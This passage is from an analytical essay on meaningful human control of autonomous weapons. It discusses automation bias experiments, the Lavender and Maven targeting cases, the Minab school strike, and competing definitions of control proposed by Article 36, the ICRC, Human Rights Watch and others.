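Critics add that a plan can leave too much undecided even if nothing changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider a Dutch approach that locates human control in the planning stage. They find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which attackers come across unplanned, and deeply problematic when someone activates a weapon among civilians. The philosopher Peter Asaro warned that the complexity of military planning could become a "smoke screen" obscuring the human assessment of targets. These objections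 are strongest when the plan names only a category of target and the weapon has to find the individual targets.

The operator who approves a strike by reflex is one person in a long process, and others may have thought hard about the strike. Suppose a sailor presses the consent button of a missile-defense system by reflex, but her captain spent the morning deciding when the system should recommend firing. On Meier's view that human involvement runs through a weapon's whole development and use, this attack may involve plenty of human judgment. The button example is therefore damaging only if nobody else exercised the judgment that the operator didn't. This helps the intention account by explaining why some button presses matter so little, but it also means that a defender of the account can't treat every reflexive approval as a failure.

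### Does the reflexive operator have "meaningful" control?

The 2018 paper credits the operator with "meaningful control", a phrase very close to the name of the rival standard. This leaves it open to the charge of equivocation, or using a word in two senses as if it had only one. If "meaningful" has the sense that Roff and Moyes gave it, the example contradicts itself, because their second premise denies that this operator has meaningful control. If it means only that the buttons work, the example is coherent but is no objection to the rival standard.

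The charge has good support in how others used the phrase "meaningful human control" before and after the American paper of August 2018. Horowitz and Scharre identified three components of such control, the first being that operators make "informed, conscious decisions" about the use of weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that states had added qualifiers such as "meaningful" to emphasize that control should not be illusory. Kakko describes a person in a box who answers yes or no to a computer's suggestions and, having no reason to doubt it, always agrees. In his terms, this is human control but not meaningful human control.

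A defender of the American argument can point to its exact wording, which is that the operator "might be able to" exercise meaningful control. An operator can have a clear display, good training, enough time and a working veto, and still press the button without thinking. On this reading the example is consistent even if "meaningful" has its thick sense, because someone can have the ability to exercise control without using it. The example also matters in practice, because governments can inspect equipment and training much more easily than attention. A weapon could pass every inspection for meaningful control and still have an operator who presses the button reflexively.

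This reply is correct, but the directive's standard of judgment has the same weakness, since a design can allow judgment that no one exercises.

The other reply is to accept the thick sense of "control" but question whether we still need the word. If an operator has control only when she understands and thinks about the strike, then we cared about her judgment all along and might as well say so. Roff herself came close to this view in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, which she wrote after a 2024 conference in Vienna. She argued that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" mean essentially the same thing.

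Other critics would resist the merger. Human Rights Watch (2020) called control "a stronger and broader term" than judgment. Probably the best reason for this view comes from Article 36 (2016), which says that people need some form of control to act on their judgment. Suppose the radar hunt's commander learns, ten minutes after launch, that a column of refugees has entered the area. She correctly judges that the attack should stop, but without a link to the weapon she can't stop it. Together, the reflexive operator and this commander show that control and judgment are each worth little without the other.

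Part of this point is compatible with the intention account. The commander had some control, because she could have refused to launch or chosen a shorter search. Whether control that ends at launch is enough remains in dispute. The example of the reflexive operator can't settle that, because the problem there is the operator's inattention, not when control ends.

### A commander who launches by reflex

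People can also be thoughtless before launch. Suppose planning software proposes areas for loitering munitions to search, and a tired commander accepts each proposal at a glance, without looking at the map. She has no part in the attack after launch. She has done the same thing as the reflexive operator, but earlier, and she belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

A human decision, whether at launch or at the moment of attack, seems to be worth something only if the person thinks about it. If one thoughtless approval were a reason to stop requiring a decision at the moment of attack, one thoughtless launch would be a reason to stop requiring one at launch, which nobody in this debate wants to accept.

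A supporter of the intention account can agree, and can add that the account doesn't assume that early decisions are good. It explicitly requires judgment, so a commander who launches by reflex fails to meet it, even though an operator who acts by reflex would meet a standard that required only a button press. The supporter can also argue that the planning stage is a better time to think. A commander choosing a search area may have hours, a staff and a lawyer, while an operator facing an incoming missile may have a few seconds.

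The critic's best answer is that if a commander launches by reflex but an operator must later approve the dive, someone still has a chance to notice the refugees. If nobody can intervene after the launch, that chance is lost. A single thoughtless launch may also hit many targets, and Article 36's *The road ahead for autonomous weapons* asks how many a weapon might strike after one press of a button. An operator who approves ten strikes by reflex has at least ten chances to start paying attention, while a commander who releases a weapon against ten targets has one.

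That answer assumes that the later operator sometimes pays attention, and that the prospect of a later check doesn't make the commander more careless at launch. An operator who never refuses only adds delay, but one who refuses even a small share of bad recommendations could save many lives over a long campaign. The case for keeping the button therefore depends on how real operators behave.

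## How much judgment do people exercise when they approve a machine's recommendations?

The most direct evidence would be records of how often weapon operators refuse a machine's recommendation, and how often they are right to. Armed forces seldom release such records, so most of what outsiders know comes from experiments on civilians and students, and from reports about attacks that went wrong. Experimenters can control what people see but can't make them believe they are killing someone. The reports concern real killings, but the sample is skewed because journalists rarely hear about strikes an attentive operator stopped.

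### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Some are errors of commission, as when an operator approves a strike on a school because a system labeled it a barracks. Others are errors of omission, as when nobody looks for refugees because the system raised no alert.

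Deferring to a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. If a system distinguishes tanks from tractors better than its operator does, she should usually accept its classification. People also make the opposite mistake of relying on a system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. So an operator who overrules a machine isn't necessarily exercising better judgment than one who accepts its recommendation.

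The roboticist Noel Sharkey applies psychology's distinction between automatic and deliberate reasoning to this problem. Automatic reasoning is fast and takes little effort, and people use it for routine tasks such as driving home. Deliberate reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory. Sharkey worries that people who reason automatically tend to suppress doubt, accept what fits their expectations and overlook missing evidence. These habits rarely matter in routine tasks, but an operator has to notice what is odd about a target. He therefore ranks weapons by how much room they leave for deliberation. A person who studies a target before starting an attack has the most room. Someone who approves a target that a machine has picked has less, and someone with a few seconds to veto an attack has hardly any.

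The reflexive operator in the American example is reasoning automatically. The fighter pilot with only seconds to decide may be doing the same, though the pilot's decision still depends on what the display shows.

### Three experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

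Participants who received a recommendation changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

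These differences are modest, and changing one's answer isn't the same as automation bias, since the advice was often right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task has a good reason to follow the advice of a system that has reportedly "undergone extensive testing and training". The study is therefore better evidence of how much people defer than of how often they defer when they shouldn't.

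In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample, of similar age, who had also attended university. To isolate automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves, and at cases where the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as AI background and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

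Both figures probably understate the influence of bad advice, because they seem to include cases in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI's advice matched it, leaving no reason to switch. In practice rounds the civilians were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as they had in practice, then civilians who started with the right answer gave it up about a third of the time, and cadets about a tenth. These are our own rough estimates, and the gap between the groups is wider than in the original figures.

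The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how much the AI or analyst deserved their trust. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. An operator who approved recommendations by reflex would not adjust their trust to evidence about reliability, so doing so is a fairly good sign of judgment.

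We can't conclude that West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets had volunteered, knew more about AI, and took part three years after the civilians. A student taking a twelve-minute survey is also in a very different situation from an officer late in a long shift.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with more dramatic results. The researchers told 135 people that they were directing armed drones, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A talkative humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then keep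 or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of these cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. People who gave in were no more confident afterward, so the robot seems to have changed their answers without convincing them.

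These participants still exercised some judgment. By our calculation from the published figures, when the robot's answer differed from theirs, they abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their incorrect ones. Someone who obeyed blindly would have abandoned every answer. When the robot was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer about a third of the time. A supporter of the approval button can argue that without a human, the wrong answer would have stood every time, but a critic can reply that the same people had been right 72% of the time before the robot gave its answer.

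Unsurprisingly, the share of correct answers that people abandoned varied widely across these results, from about a tenth to more than half. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to leave people unsure of what they had seen, gave them no feedback on their accuracy, and said they weren't modeling real military procedures. Participants also deferred more to the robot when they considered it intelligent.

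In all three experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may make people look more independent than real operators are. An operator who approves strikes often sees the recommendation first, and so may never form a view that could conflict with it. If the order matters as much as it seems to, a simple safeguard would be to ask reviewers to classify a target themselves before the system shows its classification.

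### What does the operator add?

If the operator and the machine almost always agree, it is hard to tell from the outside whether she is checking its work or copying it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the person contributes. They ask how well an observer who knew only the machine's output could predict what the whole system would do. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, their formula is:

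Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is whether an attack takes place. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and changing the sign. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the classification is known. The share is 0 if the classification always determines whether an attack takes place, and 1 if it provides no information about this.

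For example, suppose a machine examines 100 objects and labels 50 of them as targets. The operator approves attacks on 45 of those, rejects the other five, and attacks nothing else. Overall, she attacks 45 of the 100 objects, which gives an entropy of 0.993 bits. For the 50 objects labeled harmless, no uncertainty remains. For the 50 labeled as targets, the chance of an attack is 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits. The average over all 100 objects is 0.234 bits, so the operator's share is 0.234 / 0.993, or about 24%. If she had approved all 50 attacks, her share would have been zero.

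Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideal operator, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how sensitive the machine is, meaning how well it tells targets from other things. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her share falls below 20%, even though she always makes the final decision. When both are highly and equally sensitive, her share is between 40% and 60%. They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile".

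The ideal operator has no automation bias and defers because it is rational to do so. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that people are approving recommendations by reflex. As machines improve, we should expect even conscientious operators to contribute less.

But the model measures influence rather than judgment. Our operator would get the same 24% if she had chosen the five targets to reject at random. The measure also doesn't account for what was at stake. An operator who approves 999 attacks and stops one on a hospital has a tiny share of the outcomes, but few people would say that her presence made no difference.

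The model is most useful for identifying when a person can contribute to a decision, which requires her to have information the machine lacks or different priorities. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and her share is below 10% when they require similar evidence before attacking. Her share rises to between 40% and 50% if she requires far more or far less evidence than the machine is programmed to require. An operator who cares more about sparing civilians than the designers did may therefore have a substantial effect, even if the machine is better at identifying targets.

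### The Patriot shoot-downs and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that should tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They also blame an organizational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

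The crews may have approved the system's recommendations by reflex. But if an army teaches its crews to trust a system more than they should, a soldier who trusts it is following her training. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures, and would trace such errors to senior officers' decisions rather than the operator's own bias. More vigilance at the console might still have helped, but the commanders who chose the settings and the training had far more time to think.

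The figure of about twenty seconds per target in Gaza comes from the Israeli magazine *+972*, which in April 2024 quoted intelligence officers who had worked with the Lavender system. They said that their main check was whether the target was a man. If that is true, their approval did respond to something on the screen, but only to one fact, which doesn't distinguish a fighter from a civilian. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

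Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people reviewed Lavender's recommendations in only seconds were probably wrong, and cite a later *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike.

Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the attacks involved enough judgment. A reviewer who follows a rule that accepts weak evidence can work slowly and carefully and still approve many wrong targets. The most important decision would then be the one made by the commanders who set the threshold for evidence. The published accounts conflict on how long the reviews took, and outsiders can't tell which are right without the military's records.

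### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The *Washington Post* reported that the system identified nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the system included Anthropic's language model Claude.

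If one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, she would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people dividing the work around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target.

The figure of twenty people has a precedent. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven with only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 2,000 people had worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours, each target would have received 48 person-hours of work.

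But people may have done much of the work before the war began. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for years, and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Twenty people working eight hours a day for three weeks could have spent more than three hours on each of 1,000 targets. But if several officials had to approve every target in turn, each would have had less time. We also can't infer how many targets the reviewers rejected from the number a system suggests.

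The reviewers may also have had to check more than whether a site was military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans covering munitions and attack routes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Twenty-nine minutes is a long time to confirm that a building is a radar station, but much less so if the reviewer also has to find out who lives next door and whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

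The figure of 1,000 targets is compatible with anything from a glance at each one to a fairly thorough review. To narrow this down, we would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, when, with what information, and how often they rejected one.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Air Force Times reported that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

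The best-supported explanation is that the Americans used outdated targeting data. By March 11 a military investigation had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and had relied on such data, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems didn't share data with one another, as The Decoder recounts.

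The role of AI is much less clear. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not been decisive in choosing the target. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI, outdated satellite images and staff cuts among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

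These reports don't necessarily conflict. Maven may have recommended the school because an old file listed it as part of the base, and people may then have approved the recommendation because they trusted the system. But there is no public proof of this. We don't know whether Maven proposed the target itself or passed on an entry that analysts had made years before, how long anyone reviewed the target, or whether a staff without Maven would have noticed the mistake.

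The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, and the Pentagon had still not published its review. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that lawmakers were calling for its release. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the review would not be released until after November 3 at the earliest.

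Maven supports people's decisions and Tomahawks fly to targets that people give them, so the strike is not an example of an autonomous weapon choosing a target. But it suggests that time to deliberate is not enough. As Semafor pointed out, the site would have looked like an ordinary military target to anyone working from the old information. A reviewer with that information would probably have approved the strike even if she had spent an hour on the file instead of a minute. She needed a current photograph, or a procedure that required her to ask for one.

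### Do these systems erode moral agency?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz traces the problem to AI targeting systems themselves, not just to careless operators or old files. She argues that these systems shape what operators notice, how quickly they must act and which options they consider, so they don't fit the usual view of a weapon as a tool that its user directs and answers for. In her view, the systems progressively limit the capacities people need to act as moral agents, by restricting how they think, what they can know and how much time they have.

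One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army program for ground vehicles. Its goal was to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The system gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. An operator might think hard about every object on such a list but never ask why those objects were on it.

The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues supports part of this argument, since people who had done reasonably well alone did much worse when a machine gave them confident advice. The evidence gives less support to the idea that the technology itself determines the result. West Point cadets and civilians saw the same aircraft and received the same kind of advice, but the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often. Something about the people therefore mattered, though training may not explain the whole difference.

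Working conditions also affect how much judgment people exercise. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less to see and sometimes less time. Kahn and colleagues review earlier research which found that the best interfaces encourage users to check the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely.

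The same review also found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A plausible reason is that they rarely see the consistent machine fail. Someone who reviews twenty targets a day from a system that errs once in a thousand will encounter an error about once every fifty working days. Armed forces could insert known false targets to keep reviewers alert, as airport security services do with images of weapons, but reviewing these would take up time the system is meant to save.

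Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger lies in how people use and over-rely on military AI, not in the technology itself. Schwarz, who rejects the separation of technology from its use, could object to this distinction. An army that adopts a system to strike faster is unlikely to give its reviewers the extra time they need. This seems right about the incentives, but it means that judgment erodes because of choices about staffing, speed and training, which a military could make differently.

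US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A program that compares current satellite images with old files might well have detected the school's new wall and separate entrance. Such a program would help most if it showed reviewers the discrepancy and they had time to investigate it. If it only marked targets as verified, reviewers would just have another recommendation to accept.

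## What do advocates of meaningful human control ask for, and is it manual control?

Hardly any advocates of meaningful human control ask only for a person with an approval button. If they did, the evidence about hurried and poorly informed reviewers would be a serious problem for their position. Advocates also disagree with one another more than the shared phrase suggests. Some would accept a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, while others want a person to choose almost every target.

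### The papers of 2013

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note concluded that this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. The promise and the note are consistent only if setting up a weapon's mission counts as controlling it. Article 36 replied that anyone using an autonomous weapon would set some parameters for it, so this alone can't be enough.

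The group asked for three things. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aim, the weapon's effects, and why a particular object has been proposed as a target. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

These requirements apply to each attack, but Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Many people later shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that the shorter phrase could refer to control over the weapon, over its critical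 functions, or over each attack. The difference matters because a commander might control an attack quite well by choosing its place and time while a machine performs the critical functions of finding and striking the target.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the memorandum with the "fire button" example, applied the idea to artillery shells such as the SMArt 155. A commander chooses the area the shell will search. After that she has no control, and the shell strikes the first object that matches its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 held that people control such a weapon through the target parameters, the search area and the length of time it operates. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, the commander can be expected to know what else the shell might hit.

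The group didn't declare these shells acceptable. It noted that a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine, and asked governments to explain how they had decided that the limits were tight enough. It also worried that armed forces would cite better sensors to justify letting weapons search ever larger areas for ever longer. But even in this first year, it asked mostly about targets, places and times rather than manual control.

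### The elements of control

In April 2016 Roff and Moyes gave a fuller account, and Moyes wrote a separate background paper for Article 36. Both papers list four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected, fails without causing a disaster, and makes sense to the people who actually use it.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome she wants, the weapon, and the place where she will use it.
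3. A person judges and acts in time, and there is potential for timely intervention afterward.
4. People are accountable, including those who produce and maintain the weapon as well as the commander.

The second element brings this standard close to the intention account. Moyes described control over a weapon as "a mechanism for achieving commander's 'intent'" and said that predictability links that intent to the outcome. He argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less predictability and therefore less control. If the commander in the radar hunt doubled the sides of her square and the length of the search, she would have to understand four times as much ground for twice as long. But a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

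Moyes gave two reasons why time reduces control. People and objects may enter or leave the area, and the commander may change her mind. The cease-fire case is an example of the second. Supporters of the intention account and supporters of meaningful human control could therefore both object to that strike because the commander no longer wants it.

Roff and Moyes wrote that the intervention in the third element could come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. The two-hour timer on the radar munition might count as such a process, although it can't respond to refugees. Moyes's own paper is a little stricter. It says that a weapon operating for a longer period may need some capacity for timely intervention to stay under the necessary control.

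Roff and Moyes are much less flexible about where in the chain of command control must lie. They distinguish control before a war, through design and training, from control during attacks and accountability afterward. They argue that neither good design nor a general's orders for a whole campaign can replace control during attacks. In their view, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a person's order, and people must make a separate legal judgment about each attack.

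This rule is meant to stop the word "attack" from being applied too broadly. Suppose a weapon can strike every enemy tank in a province. An army might call this a single attack, so that one decision at headquarters covers a hundred strikes in places the commander knows little about. Moyes thought it might be reasonable to treat a group of fighting vehicles as one target if they were in a fairly bounded area that the commander knew. As the vehicles spread out, she knows less about the area they cover, and at some point it becomes unreasonable to make a legal assessment of the group as a whole. He admitted that neither the law nor his four elements determine where that point is.

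Article 36 left this gap on purpose. Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly shows that governments still have to define the control they require, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would raise the same question. According to Roff's later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate a ban. A vague phrase is useful for starting negotiations, but it is little help to an officer deciding whether to launch a munition.

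### A version that accepts existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre tried to make the standard usable by looking at how people already fight. They argued that states would never adopt a definition that rules out weapons in uncontroversial use. For instance, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot.

Horowitz and Scharre require that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers and testers must also make effective control possible, and operators must have proper training. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch can meet all these conditions if the people launching it understand how it will behave.

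They contrasted this with a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns for limits on these weapons. ICRAC asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to notice and react to changes. It also asked for active thought, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without perfect awareness, and without a way to call off an attack after launch, since at least the invention of the catapult.

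This is a good objection to applying ICRAC's standard to every weapon, but a weaker one to applying it only to autonomous weapons. A rock lands roughly where someone threw it, usually within seconds, whereas the radar munition may choose its target an hour and a half after launch. One could reasonably require a means of calling off the attack only for weapons that choose targets after people release them. "Full" awareness is still too much to ask, and Horowitz and Scharre sensibly preferred Article 36's word, "adequate".

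Horowitz and Scharre's approach has its own weakness, because a widespread practice can be a bad one. The Patriot crews who defaulted to automated settings were following established practice. Horowitz and Scharre might reply that those crews lacked proper training and so did not meet the third condition.

They also left open whether the person in control should be whoever sets the rules of engagement, orders a particular attack, or even designs the weapon. Roff and Moyes insist that it be the person who orders the particular attack. If setting the rules of engagement were enough, very few weapons would fail the requirement for meaningful human control.

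This stems from a disagreement about what the standard is for. Horowitz and Scharre describe one view in which meaningful human control is a principle of design and use that helps people comply with existing law. In another view, it is an additional rule, which could make a weapon illegal even if people could use it while complying fully with every other rule. They reply that anyone who wants an additional rule must identify a problem that existing law doesn't solve, and they suggest three candidates: accountability, moral responsibility, and weapons that cause great harm when they malfunction.

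### Control at the time of attack, and control over effects

Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets. In May 2025 it added that control should be exercised "at the time of attack, not long before", because a person has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that may change quickly. It also argued that a kill switch makes control meaningful only if the operator has enough time to use it. It didn't specify in that passage how long before an attack is "long before", though thirty seconds is presumably acceptable and a day is presumably too long.

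The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of war, holds that users must be able to understand, predict and limit a weapon's effects. ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) bases the need for human control on both law and ethics. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, and for limits on the rest, including human supervision and the ability to intervene. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. In August 2026, ICRC (2026) again proposed limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than objects like bridges, which become military objectives only when, for example, an army uses them.

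The radar hunt does well on some of these points. An air-defense radar is military by nature, and the commander has limited the area and the time. She can predict that the munition will dive at something that emits the right signal, but she can't predict where that will be or who will be near it. She also can't supervise the munition, because it has no radio link. The ICRC would probably object to that, though it would not object to the type of target.

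### Matching the level of control to the weapon

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini make the most detailed proposal in *Filling the Empty Box*. They conceded that the requirement was so far "little more than an empty box". To give it content, they ask what people object to in autonomous weapons and what a human would have to do to remove each objection.

People object that autonomous weapons will break the laws of war, that nobody will be held responsible for the results, and that a machine will make decisions about human lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* therefore gives humans three roles. A person must act as a fail-safe, keeping a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. A person must be in a position to bear legal responsibility if the weapon does something unlawful. And a moral agent,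 rather than a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

How closely a person must be involved to fill these roles depends on the weapon and the setting. To describe the possibilities, they adapt a scale from Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, who drew on research into how people supervise machines. It has five levels:

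1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

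"If-then" rules assign a level to each use of a weapon. The "if" part covers the mission, its location, and how the weapon works. For example, if a system only defends an occupied site against incoming rockets, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it (level 4). Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome could operate under such a rule.

Level 1 or 2 applies unless states have agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that level 3 may be enough when people have chosen the targets during planning, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, are reasons for stricter control. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

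In the radar hunt, almost every factor supports strict control. The mission is offensive, nobody has found the targets yet, and the radar vehicles have crews. Civilians drive through the area, and the munition loiters. Under the model, the munition would need control at level 1 or 2, but it operates at level 5. The commander's careful planning and two-hour limit don't change this.

She could comply by fitting the munition with a radio link, so that it reports the signals it finds and an operator chooses which radar to attack. Or she could send an unarmed drone to find a radar and then fire a missile at the radar. Either way, the enemy might jam the link, or the radar crew might switch it off and drive away while the operator was deciding. In an empty desert, level 3 might be enough, but only if states had agreed to such an exception and a person had confirmed that no civilians were there.

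A link alone wouldn't make the operator a good fail-safe. If her screen shows only the words "air-defense radar", she has no more information than the munition does and can't notice the refugees. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require that people be able to understand the machine's data and get an explanation of why it proposes a target. They want training against automation bias as well. In this case, a camera might help more than an explanation of how the munition classified the signal.

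Like the loop labels, the levels describe a person's position, not how well she thinks. An operator who always attacks the program's top suggestion is at level 2, while the commander who studied the area for two days is at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini could answer that the operator isn't acting as a fail-safe, so her control isn't meaningful whatever her level. That answer fits their three roles, but it means a government could follow every "if-then" rule and still lack meaningful human control.

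The roles also don't all justify the same level of control. A commander who understands the munition and launches it anyway can bear a good deal of responsibility without a radio link to it. The demand for a person at the end of the process therefore rests mainly on the need for a fail-safe and on the moral objection to machines making such decisions. Someone who rejects the moral objection could accept level 5 wherever a late human check would prevent very few mistakes.

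The strict default may be the hardest part for governments to accept. If every exception needs agreement among all the parties, as CCW decisions do, a single government could block an exception for a rival's missile defenses. A treaty could reduce this problem by including the obvious exceptions from the start. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states that seek less control to bear the burden, but new kinds of weapons would probably appear faster than states could agree on rules for them.

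### Do they want manual control?

The main versions of meaningful human control differ considerably on whether a person has to operate the weapon step by step.

| Version | What a person must do | Does the radar hunt pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Make an informed, conscious decision to use a weapon she understands | Possibly, if her information is good enough |
| Roff and Moyes | Order each attack, with good information about a bounded area and time | Unclear, since she has no particular radar in mind |
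| ICRC | Limit the targets, area and duration, and supervise the weapon | No, because she can't supervise it |
| Human Rights Watch | Exercise control at the time of the attack | Probably not, if the munition dives long after launch |
| ICRAC (2014) | Know the target area fully and be able to call off the attack | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Choose each target, unless states have agreed on an exception | No |

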